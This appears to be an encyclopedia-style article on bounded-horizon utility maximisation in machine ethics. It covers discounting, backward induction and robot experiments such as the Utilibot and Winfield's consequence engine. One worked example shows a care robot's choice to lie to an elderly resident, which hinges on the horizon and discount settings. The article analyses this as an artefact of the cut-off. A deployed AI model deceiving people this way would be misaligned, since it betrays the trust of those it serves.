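# Bounded-horizon utility maximisation in machine ethics agents

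## The decision rule and where it comes from

Bounded-horizon utility maximisation is a rule by which an artificial agent chooses actions on moral grounds. The agent predicts the states that each available action would lead to over a limited number of steps, scores each state for how morally good or bad it is, and takes the action with the highest total score. The rule belongs to machine ethics, which studies how to get autonomous systems to behave ethically. It derives from act consequentialism, the view in moral philosophy that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Act utilitarianism, the best-known form of that view, ranks consequences by the total well-being they contain.

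### The rule and a worked case

In one sentence: take the action that leads to the highest total of moral utility over the next H steps, where every step of delay multiplies the utility by a discount factor γ. As a formula:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, U(s_t)$$

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the state that follows action a, and later states continue up to s_H. U is moral utility, the number the agent assigns to a state. H is the horizon, the number of future steps that enter the choice, and γ lies between 0 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights the total for each possible outcome by its probability and compares the resulting expected moral utilities. *Bounded Morality* (2026) uses the same sum to represent act utilitarianism and treats it as a truncated version of the true objective.

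Take a robot that looks after the home of one elderly resident. The kitchen floor is dirty, the resident will soon come in for lunch, and the robot can mop now or wait until lunch is over. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the choice needs: whether the floor is dirty, wet or dry, where the resident is, whether she is hurt. An action is something the robot can do in a state, here mopping or waiting. Suppose that a clean kitchen scores +4, a dirty one 0 and an injured resident −40, and that a wet floor gives one chance in four of a fall. (The numbers are for illustration only.)

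| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop now | Floor clean but wet: +4 | Resident walks in; −40 with probability 1/4, +4 otherwise: expected −7 | Resident still hurt, or floor still clean: expected −7 |
| Wait | Floor dirty: 0 | Resident eats and leaves: 0 | Robot has mopped: +4 |

With γ at 0.9, the value of the first step is multiplied by 0.9, the second by 0.81 and the third by 0.729. The present state, a dirty floor, counts in full but is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Over three steps, mopping now totals −7.17 and waiting totals +2.92, so the robot waits. Over one step, the totals are 3.6 and 0, so the robot mops. Only H differs between the two calculations; the kitchen and the robot's values are the same.

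The discount factor also affects the decision. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), a factor of 0 means that only the immediate consequences of an action are relevant, and a factor of 1 means that all future times have equal value. At γ = 0, however, the formula above counts only the present state, which no action can change, so every action ties. For the formula to count immediate consequences, delays have to be counted from the first state after the action. Heavy discounting with γ above 0 can have the same effect as a short horizon. In the kitchen, any γ below 4/11 (about 0.36) makes the robot mop even with H = 3, because the possible fall is discounted too heavily to outweigh one clean floor now.

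The total for waiting also rests on the assumption that the robot will mop after lunch and earn the +4 at step 3. If it never mopped, waiting would earn 0. An action's total therefore depends on the agent's policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the quality of an action by the quality of the best action at each moment it leads to, weighted by the probability of reaching that moment. If the agent then falls short of its own best policy, the first action is rated too highly. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) starts with a logic of obligation for a single moment, which takes no account of what the agent will do or ought to do later, and adds a separate operator for the obligations of an agent that will always follow its optimal policy.

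The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition, which in a moral agent is the moral utility. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, the chance of a fall depends on whether the floor is wet, however it got wet. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) adds the horizon as a fifth component and lets the policy depend on the time as well as the state. In the kitchen example, the robot should wait with three steps left but mop with one step left, even though the floor is equally dirty and the resident equally close, because with one step left the fall would come after the horizon and so isn't counted.

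The rule falls between a one-step choice and an unlimited horizon. In a one-step choice (H = 1), the agent scores the state that each action produces next, picks the action with the best score, and ignores later states. With an unlimited horizon, the agent needs another way to keep the total finite, usually a γ below 1 or a model with end states after which nothing more accrues, and its best policy need not track how much time remains. The logic in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* stops its recursion at an end state, or at a state from which later choices make no difference to the available utility (in practice, a difference smaller than some ε). The length of the look-ahead therefore depends on the model, whereas the designer of a bounded-horizon agent would fix it in advance.

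Act consequentialism sets no limit on the horizon. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* treats a decision as a branching point in the universe and includes all of an action's future consequences in its expected value. A designer who stops after H steps therefore needs a reason from outside the moral theory, and the obvious one is limited computation. In *Bounded Morality*, a utilitarian agent with a fixed computing budget devotes most of it to representing as many affected individuals as it can and settles for a moderate H.

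### From Gips to the Utilibot

The rule's working parts go back at least to a workshop talk in Florida in May 1991. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked what a robot would need in order to reason as a consequentialist, and listed four things:

1. a description of how the world stands;
2. a procedure that produces the candidate actions;
3. a predictor that works out, from the present situation and a candidate action, what situation the action would lead to;
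4. a measure of how good or desirable a situation is.

The robot would then choose the action that causes the greatest good. In MDP terms, the first item supplies the states, the second the actions, the third the transition probabilities and the fourth U. Gips placed the ethics only in the fourth item, though he acknowledged that a program for the third would be extremely difficult to write.

The list does not include H. Gips wrote of "the situation that would result", which is a single situation at an unspecified time. A minute after the robot mops, the floor is clean, but ten minutes later a woman may be lying injured on it. The designer therefore has to decide how many times to apply the third item, using each predicted situation as the next starting point. If there is more than one future situation to evaluate, the designer also has to decide how to combine their scores, which is the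 purpose of the sum over time and γ. Gips also used a sum, but it was over persons, with a weight for each.

He did not recommend the design either. He thought consequentialist theories looked at first glance the most "scientific" and the easiest to put into a robot, but he saw a tremendous problem in predicting pleasure or well-being in units that can be added across people. Systems of moral rules seemed more promising to him.

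Philosophy has a gap similar to the one in his list. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that philosophers' proposals for deciding between moral theories typically do not explicitly account for sequences of decisions. In the philosopher William MacAskill's framework, for instance, theories rank options that each correspond to a whole possible world. A robot can choose only small actions, such as turning a wheel or moving a mop, and each action affects both what happens and which moral choices the robot will face later.

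Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed a design that accounted for the sequence. The Utilibot was to be a home robot that would do chores and act to protect the health of the person it lived with. One of his examples was mopping a floor that the resident might cross. The robot would time the mopping by her usual movements and her calendar and, if in doubt, ask her whether she would be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

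Cloos gave the same answer to two existing objections to utilitarian machines. The first was that act utilitarianism demands the act that will in fact turn out best, which would take omniscience. The second was that no machine can calculate all the consequences of all actions for everyone for all time. He replied that most utilitarians use the principle of utility as a criterion of what makes an act right and leave the method of deciding open. A robot may therefore decide by expected utility, using what it can predict. This argument naturally permits a bounded horizon, although Cloos did not use it for that purpose. It does not show that any particular shortcut matches the criterion well, and in the kitchen H = 1 matches it badly.

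His software, the Wellnet, had four modules. Two were Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. One modelled the resident's health, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure, and the other modelled hazards in the home. Both networks were dynamic, meaning that the program copied them forward one time step at a time to estimate the probabilities of later states from present readings. The third module joined the two networks and added the robot's possible actions and the utility of their outcomes, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature above 108°F scored −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800.

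Cloos wrote that these three modules fall short when the best result depends on a sequence of choices rather than a single decision, so he added a fourth module, a planner. It turns the model into an MDP and solves it by policy iteration. The planner starts from some policy, works out the long-run value of every state under it, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. His example of a delayed harm is a robot that sprays cleaning fluid near food on a countertop. The sprayed fruit injures nobody until somebody eats it, so the robot has to connect the spraying with the later injury.

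The word "utility" has a different meaning in the planner. Cloos used "reward" there for the short-term value of being in a state (corresponding to U in the formula above) and "utility" for the long-term value of all the states likely to follow.

The Utilibot design has no stated horizon or discount factor. Its policy assigns a decision to every state the robot might enter, regardless of the time remaining, and the usual form of policy iteration is for problems without a last step. The Utilibot is therefore closer to the unlimited case than to the bounded one, though it supplied the predictive model and the planning over a sequence.

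Nobody seems to have built the system Cloos proposed, and he described his paper as a sketch of a potential implementation. His design combined existing products, including a commercial floor-mopping robot and a vital-signs monitor developed by NASA. He suggested testing it in a sensor-equipped laboratory home but reported no trial. He gave only a few paragraphs to version 2.0, which would have added pleasure and pain to the calculation, and version 3.0, which would have added a second person.

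### How many designs look ahead

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest count of such systems, covering 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. It lists nine entries as purely consequentialist and fifteen under rule- and duty-based ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that nearly all consequentialist implementations use act utilitarianism. The survey included systems that existed only as a description detailed enough to implement, so nine is not a count of working machines. One of the nine is the Utilibot, which Tolmeijer and colleagues call a realistic thought experiment and for which they record no evaluation.

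Tolmeijer and colleagues do not count how many systems looked beyond a single action. Going by their short descriptions, two of the nine clearly plan over a sequence of decisions. These are the Utilibot and a 2016 system by Abel and colleagues, which uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes the ethical principle in the 2016 system as a hidden utility function that the agent must learn from its environment. Three more entries concern robots that simulate the results of a candidate action before taking it, and two others score each option and pick the top one. The remaining two are hard to place from their descriptions. On this evidence, only a minority of the nine planned over several moral decisions, and the nine were themselves a minority of the systems surveyed. Tolmeijer and colleagues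 list deciding how far in time to aggregate consequences as one of the practical difficulties of consequentialism.

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues found that most existing systems still greedily select the immediately preferred action. This finding fits the systems in the 2020 survey, but it fits less well with work that applies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error a policy that earns as much reward as possible. That method involves sequences of decisions, whatever the moral theory.

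*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work on reinforcement learning in machine ethics up to January 2024. Its table of ethical theories has twelve consequentialist entries (eleven papers, since one appears twice), twelve deontological ones and thirteen that rely on the values of human experts. The consequentialist figure is uncertain because the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms, and because the review gives its total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. The breakdown by component is more informative about the decision rule. Twenty-two entries put the ethics into the reward function, more than into any other part of the learning system, and some of those encode duties or social norms. An agent with ethics in its reward function adds up moral scores over time even when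 its designers had no consequentialist theory in mind.

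## Adding and discounting moral utility over a fixed number of steps

An agent that adds up moral scores needs a fixed rule for which steps to add and how much weight each one gets. The sums are simpler if moral utility belongs to transitions instead of states. Let R(s, a, s′) be the moral utility of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The present state then drops out, and the first result of an action counts in full. Over a horizon of H steps, the undiscounted total is

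$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The discounted and undiscounted sums are the same when γ = 1. Kolker and colleagues plan with the undiscounted sum. The discounted sum in *Bounded Morality* runs from t = 0 to t = H, so a horizon of 2 in that paper covers three scores.

### How the horizon and the discount factor decide a case

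Suppose the resident asks the home robot whether her daughter is visiting today, and the daughter is not. The robot can say yes (action A). That yields 5 now, because she is delighted, and −3 at each later step, because she sits at the window waiting. Or the robot can say no and keep her company (action B), which yields 1 at every step. The numbers are only an illustration. With γ = 1, the totals are:

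| Horizon | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| H = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Tie |
| H = 3 | 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | B |

With discounting, A's total at H = 3 is 5 − 3γ − 3γ² and B's is 1 + γ + γ². B's total is higher only if γ + γ² exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.618. At γ = 0.65 the robot tells her the truth, and at γ = 0.6 it lies. Looking further ahead lowers the threshold, to about 0.544 at H = 4 and 0.519 at H = 5, but the threshold always stays above 0.5, so if γ is 0.5 or less, the robot lies however many steps it adds up.

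H and γ, usually treated as technical settings, determine here whether the robot deceives someone, even though the moral scores stay the same. A model of content moderation in *Bounded Morality* shows the same kind of reversal at γ = 0.9. A platform can sanction either two extremist users or those two and the user who connects them to the moderates. The wider sanction scores better at H = 2 (−0.088 against −0.297), but the narrower one scores better at H = 10 (−0.581 against −0.715) because the connector's resentment spreads slowly through the network.

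Mathematically, a horizon is a form of discounting. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the discount factor change from step to step and obtains the finite-horizon problem by setting the factor to zero at the horizon. Before that point the factor can take any non-negative value, so a designer could give later steps more weight than earlier ones. A designer who chooses H = 3 gives the fourth step a weight of zero and needs to justify that weight like any other.

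A discount factor γ implies an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The horizon H and γ both apply to steps rather than minutes, so their effect also depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.9, an injury one hour away keeps 90% of its weight if a step lasts an hour, but less than 0.2% if a step lasts a minute.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that the form of discounting has ethical implications, such as how much priority the present has over the future, and that different moral theories may call for different discount functions. For simplicity, its experiments use γ = 1 for every theory because the episodes are short. Choosing γ = 1 takes a position on the further moral question of whether an agent may discount later consequences at all, just as choosing γ = 0.6 does.

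### Working back from the last step

The totals for A and B assume that the robot chooses once and keeps to its choice. In practice the resident may ask again. Suppose there are two states. In the first, "open", she has no false belief, and the robot can lie (5 now, then she is misled) or tell the truth (1 now, and the state stays open). In the second, "misled", every step yields −3 whatever the robot does. The value of lying or telling the truth now depends on what the robot will do next time, and the standard way to handle that is a recursion:

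$$V(s,t) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s',t+1)\big], \qquad V(s,H) = 0$$

V(s, t) is the highest expected total the agent can still collect from state s at time t, and P is the probability of each next state. The agent takes the action that maximises expected immediate moral utility plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The condition V(s, H) = 0 means nothing after the horizon counts.

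Each value depends only on values one step later, so the agent can start at the end, where the values are all zero, and work back. This is backward induction. With H = 3 and γ = 1, it gives:

| Time | Misled | Open, if the robot lies | Open, if it tells the truth | Best action in "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 (one step left) | −3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Lie |
| t = 1 (two left) | −6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Tell the truth |
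| t = 0 (three left) | −9 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Tell the truth |

The robot tells the truth twice and then lies. As with the mopping, the harm from acting at the last step comes after the horizon. The tie at two steps has also disappeared, because telling the truth now leaves the robot able to tell the lie worth 5 later. An agent that uses a moving window, replanning a full H steps ahead after every step, would never reach that last step.

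The method rests on Bellman's theorem that the best value over n + 1 steps can be computed from the best value over n. *CertRL* (2020) contains a proof of this theorem verified by the proof-checking program Coq. In such problems, the best action normally changes with the time left. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the optimal decision rule as generally varying with the time step. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a stationary policy, one that does not depend on time, is optimal only in trivial cases.

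A discounted MDP with an unlimited horizon, finitely many states and actions, and bounded rewards always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. *From computational ethics to morality* (2023) concludes from this theorem that a fixed mapping from states to actions can achieve optimal ethical performance, provided that an MDP describes the world as the agent perceives it. In the example, with no last step and γ = 0.9, the robot always tells the truth. The conclusion doesn't hold for a bounded horizon unless the designer includes the time in the state, a reformulation that *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) mentions. "Open with one step left" and "open with three steps left" then become different states.

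The final lie is an artefact of the cut-off, but a policy that depends on time can also be useful. Kolker and colleagues describe a system that manages a business's investments and can give to charity. If giving leads back to a state in which giving again looks best, the system donates until the business is bankrupt. Under a stationary policy, the system must either give every time it reaches that state or never give there. A spending limit rules out giving every time, so charity gets nothing. Under a time-dependent policy, the system can donate for some rounds and then pursue the business's own goal.

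### Planning from a model and learning from experience

Backward induction is a planning method that computes the total from transition probabilities and moral utilities known in advance, without taking any action. A reinforcement learner estimates the discounted sum from experience. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every transition, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the score received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action.

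A learner in the robot's position might start with all its estimates at zero. The first time it lies, it receives 5 and arrives in "misled", which it still rates at zero, so it rates lying highly. Its estimate for "misled" falls only as it collects scores of −3 there, and its estimate for lying falls only when it lies again and arrives in a state it now rates as bad. A learner therefore has to encounter the harm, in reality or in a simulator, before the harm affects its choices. A planner can avoid this only if its model already connects the lie with the afternoon at the window.

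The learner also has to assume how it will act later. A common update rule assumes that it will take the best available action in the next state. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* rejects that rule for agents in which several moral theories share control. Each theory's estimates would assume that its preferred action comes next, even though the vote might select a different one, so the estimates would be unrealistically high. The paper's learner instead uses the action that the joint policy actually takes.

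*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses one method that combines learning and planning. The agent first estimates the transition probabilities from sampled transitions, then runs backward induction on the estimated model. In the guarantee for a fixed horizon, the required number of samples grows with H⁴, whereas in the guarantee for the discounted, unlimited problem it grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). The extra factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ from one time step to the next. All else equal, doubling H multiplies the sample requirement by 16, so an agent with little data about what follows its actions has a reason unrelated to ethics to keep H small.

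### The whole path, the final state or the actions

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel score a plan by its final state rather than by a sum over its steps. They give each fact a moral utility, such as −5 for the death of five people, and add up the utilities of the facts that hold in that state. They call a plan permissible for a utilitarian if no reachable state has a higher total than the plan's final state. They judge whole plans because a step-by-step judgement would forbid any action that temporarily lowers utility, even when a much better state depends on it. A sum over a long enough horizon also permits such an action.

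Lindner and colleagues model deontology, the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties rather than results, by scoring the actions themselves. A plan is permissible if none of its actions has negative utility, whatever it leads to. They compare the two principles on two standard thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them in the first by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, and in the second by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. With the paper's numbers, the final state in both cases scores 4 if the bystander acts and −4 if not, so final-state scoring requires the push as well as the pull. Action scoring permits the pull but not the push, because the modeller assigns a utility of 0 to pulling the lever and −1 to pushing the man.

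In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) turn the same two principles into instructions for a planning program. For the deontological version, they delete every bad action from the robot's list before planning starts. For the utilitarian version, they take the combination of facts with the highest utility and have the planner search for any plan that reaches it. If no plan does, they try the next best combination. If the best reachable combination leaves out the robot's original goal, they declare the task impermissible. The utilitarian search does not examine what happens on the way to the final combination.

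That omission matters in ordinary care work. Suppose the robot has to change the dressing on the resident's wound, which takes three steps. In the quick plan it pulls the old dressing off dry, cleans the raw wound and puts on a new dressing. In the gentle plan it soaks the old dressing, lifts it off and puts on a new one. Both plans end in the same state, with a clean wound, a fresh dressing and no pain, worth +6. The quick plan hurts her during the first two steps, at −4 each. (These numbers are again for illustration.)

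| Way of scoring | Quick plan | Gentle plan |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, γ = 1 | −4 − 4 + 6 = −2 | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Final state only | 6 | 6 |
| Actions | Permissible, unless the modeller has marked "pull off dry dressing" as bad | Permissible |

Only the sum includes the pain without extra work by the modeller. Lindner and colleagues are aware of this gap and leave it to the modeller to carry the relevant facts forward to the final state. Here that would mean adding a fact such as "she was in pain during the change", with a negative utility. Because this fact is either true or false, one painful step would count the same as two. To match the sum, the modeller would have to record the number of painful steps, so the final state would contain the running total that the sum already computes.

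Final-state scoring is a special case of the undiscounted sum. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls preferences "path-oblivious" if they depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends. For such preferences, each transition can be scored as the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. When these scores are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the last state minus the value of the first. With γ below 1, the intermediate values no longer cancel.

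When utility is assigned to states, summing it counts a lasting harm again at every step. In the kitchen example, a fall at step 2 adds −40 at that step and another −40 at step 3, while a fall at step 3 adds only −40 because the horizon ends there. If the −40 measures suffering per step, this repetition is correct, although the sum omits any suffering after the horizon. If it measures how bad it is that an injury happens, the designer is counting one injury twice and should attach the score to the transition in which the fall occurs.

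In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) judge a plan by its whole history rather than by a sum over time. They write each value as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and check whether the plan's history satisfies it. Under a value such as "the resident is never in pain", the gentle dressing change is the better plan. Values are ranked, and lower-ranked values matter only when plans tie on the higher-ranked ones. The drawback is that a formula is either true or false, so one painful step violates the value and a second makes the plan no worse, unless the modeller writes another formula to cover it.

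### What a sum assumes

An undiscounted sum ignores the order in which good and bad things happen, so three steps worth 1, 2 and 3 have the same total as three steps worth 3, 2 and 1. Discounting makes order matter, but only by giving earlier steps more weight. At γ = 0.9 the declining sequence totals 5.61 and the improving one 5.23, so a discounting agent prefers the decline. No γ between 0 and 1 can represent a moral view that values improvement in itself.

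The sum also doesn't reflect how goods are distributed among people. Suppose the robot looks after two residents and can visit one of them at each of six steps, for +1 a visit. Six visits to one resident total 6, and so do three visits to each. *Bounded Morality* represents contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, by adding up each person's utility over time and scoring the plan by the lowest total. The even split then scores 3 and the uneven one 0. Unlike the simple sum, this rule requires the robot to remember how many visits each resident has had.

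Additivity also requires that earlier events not affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. Promises are a counterexample. On a cool afternoon, the resident might be slightly better off watching a film than sitting in the garden. But if the robot promised her the garden that morning, many people would say the garden is the right choice. This reversal violates what Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness, the condition that two futures starting from the same state must rank the same way whatever path led there. Memorylessness gives each transition a score and a multiplier on everything that follows, so a plain sum of scores needs a stronger axiom.

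Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact condition under which a discounted sum can represent an agent's preferences. Adding the same step to the start of any two futures must multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, and this factor is the step's discount. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two futures the agent gets, one far better than the other, and one of them must begin with an extra step. With no discounting (γ = 1), the agent must be indifferent to which one is delayed.

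Bowling and colleagues prove that a score and a discount for each transition can reproduce an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy this condition and the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, completeness, requires a verdict on every pair of options, though the verdict can be indifference. That is already a strong demand on a moral theory, and Bowling and colleagues cite work on the incomparability of virtues such as justice and mercy.

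Backward induction requires a weaker assumption than ordinary addition. Kolker and colleagues assume only that an option is better overall if both its immediate results and what follows are better. They call this "additive moral worth", although it covers more than sums. One of their examples is an absolute ban on breaking the law, under which a single violation at any step makes the whole plan count as a violation and a second makes no difference.

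The usual reply to the promise example is to add the missing history to the state, so that the description of the afternoon includes "garden promised". In principle this always works. Bowling and colleagues point out that any preferences over histories that satisfy the four standard axioms can be expressed as a sum of step scores if each score may depend on everything that came before. The score of a step is then the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But such a score requires a complete memory of that history, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it. A designer can feasibly add a few facts, such as an outstanding promise, but each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and backward induction has to find a value for every state at every step.

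## Simulating future states and scoring them

An agent that simulates forward from the present state only has to predict where each candidate action leads and score the result, so it doesn't need a value for every state it might ever enter. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that does this, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They called the combination of its simulator and scoring machinery a consequence engine.

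### One cycle of the consequence engine

The engine repeats the same cycle for as long as the robot is running:

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the other agents from a tracking system, and sets its simulator to match.
2. It simulates the robot carrying out one candidate action while the other agents carry on as they are, and then does the same for the next candidate.
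3. It gives each simulated outcome a danger value for the robot and another for each of the other agents, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It applies an ethical rule to these values.
5. Once it has tested every candidate, it passes the weighted actions to the robot's controller, which selects one.

According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the simulator contains a model of the world, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's controller, so the simulated robot brakes and swerves using the same program as the real one. The design has all four parts that Gips listed in 1991.

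Winfield and colleagues explained the rule with a thought experiment. A robot and a human are moving towards a hole in the ground, and the robot can choose from four actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human at low speed |
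| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores differ between actions, so the robot ignores its own scores and drives into her, because that action scores 4 for danger to her rather than 10. If the human were not there, the robot would turn left or stand still.

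This robot ranks danger by rule and does not maximise a summed utility. The rule does not weight danger by probability, add it up over time or trade the human's danger against the robot's. Adding the two columns in the table would lead to the same choice (a total of 8 for the collision, against 10 for the next best). But if the collision rated 6 for each of them, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still and let the human fall. Under the rule, the robot would still choose the collision. A drawback of the rule is that a one-point difference in the human's danger decides the choice, even if the robot is then destroyed.

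The program on the real robot was more complicated than the rule. With many more than four candidate actions, Winfield and colleagues needed a formula for the scores, so they used one function that drew the robot towards its goal and a stronger one that drew it towards anyone in imminent danger. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe this as a weighted sum of how close the action brings the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot or a "human", and how close it brings the robot to the "humans". The formula adds up several features of one predicted outcome, but it still doesn't sum over time.

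The design nonetheless shows why look-ahead is useful. Nobody in the thought experiment is hurt at the moment of choice, so a robot that scored only the present situation would have no reason to move. Simulation lets it score the results of standing still and of acting on the same scale. The engine evaluates one decision at a time and simulates its effects over a few seconds. It uses a moving window, starting again from fresh observations in every cycle.

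### The simulation budget

The robot has to finish simulating before the situation changes much. Winfield and colleagues ran the engine every 0.5 s, and their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. Each cycle could therefore cover 0.5 × 600 = 300 s of simulated time across all candidate actions. They simulated each action 10 s ahead, which allowed about 30 actions per cycle. The simulated "human" covered 0.7 m in those 10 s.

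| Look-ahead | Actions per cycle | Distance the "human" covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 60 | 0.35 m |
| 10 s | 30 | 0.7 m |
| 20 s | 15 | 1.4 m |
| 60 s | 5 | 4.2 m |

Only the 10 s row describes the actual robot; the other rows are calculated from the same budget. Looking further ahead lets the robot detect the danger earlier, but it can then compare fewer destinations. If the look-ahead is too short, the robot may detect the danger too late to intercept anyone. At 60 s, the predicted path would be longer than the arena.

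The 30 candidate actions formed a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre around the hole and the goal. Covering the whole 2.2 by 1.8 m arena at the same density would have taken about 119 points and some 2 s of computing per cycle, four times the time available. Each candidate was also a single destination, and allowing 30 options at each of two successive decisions would make 900 sequences. Simulating 10 s of each sequence would take 15 s of computing.

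### Three trials with small robots

For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small robots designed for teaching engineering. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead, swerved to avoid collisions and could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm across. The simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with robot A over WiFi, and cameras around the arena tracked the robots.

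In the first trial, robot A was alone. Its start and goal were placed so that its ordinary drive towards the goal would have taken it into the hole, but it avoided the hole in every run. In the second trial, H set off towards the hole. In every run, robot A left its course and moved into H's path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned H away. Robot A then continued to its goal.

The third trial added a second stand-in, H2. H and H2 both faced the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, robot A rescued at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield's (2014) blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, which shares the paper's title, reports that the robot rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

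The 14 failures are the most instructive result, because robot A had time to save one of the two robots. Winfield found on the videos that robot A sometimes "dithers". It starts towards one robot, detects the danger to the other, turns, and loses the time it needed to save either. The engine gave neither robot priority, so small chance differences in position and timing determined which one robot A approached. If one cycle registered danger to H first, robot A went towards H, then turned round if the next cycle slightly favoured H2.

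In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attributed the indecision to the robot being "in effect, memoryless". It starts each cycle from the present positions and keeps no record that a rescue is already under way. They also rejected the obvious fix, remembering the first decision and sticking to it, as "just as bad". The slides give no reason, but a robot committed in this way would keep chasing H even after H had turned away by itself.

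The same lack of memory had helped in the second trial. The simulator assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed, but H did so only roughly. Because every cycle began with measured positions, prediction errors did not build up, and they shrank as robot A came closer. A better design would keep the commitment from one cycle to the next while still discarding old predictions.

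A robot that planned over sequences could also have compared "H, then H2" with "H2, then H". The three double rescues show that such a sequence was sometimes physically possible, but the engine could not represent it because each candidate was one destination with one outcome. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided against it because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should determine it.

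In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought it fair to say that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered. He adds that the robot cannot justify its decisions, which follow from harm-minimising rules set by its programmers.

### Humanoid robots and a predicted goal

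In the e-puck trials, the "human" had a heading but no destination. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a robot that inferred where the other agent was going. The experiments used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena with two marked places, A and B, one of them dangerous. One robot played the human. The other had an Ethical Layer, a separate module that checks the controller's proposed behaviour by simulation before the robot carries it out.

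About once a second, the robot compared the direction of the human's gaze with the directions of A and B and took the closer match as the human's goal. It then considered up to five destinations for itself: A, B and three points along the human's predicted path. It left out any point that it could not reach before the human. For each remaining destination, it simulated both agents walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within 0.5 m of each other. It scored the safety of each agent from the final distance d, in metres, to the dangerous place:

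$$I = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

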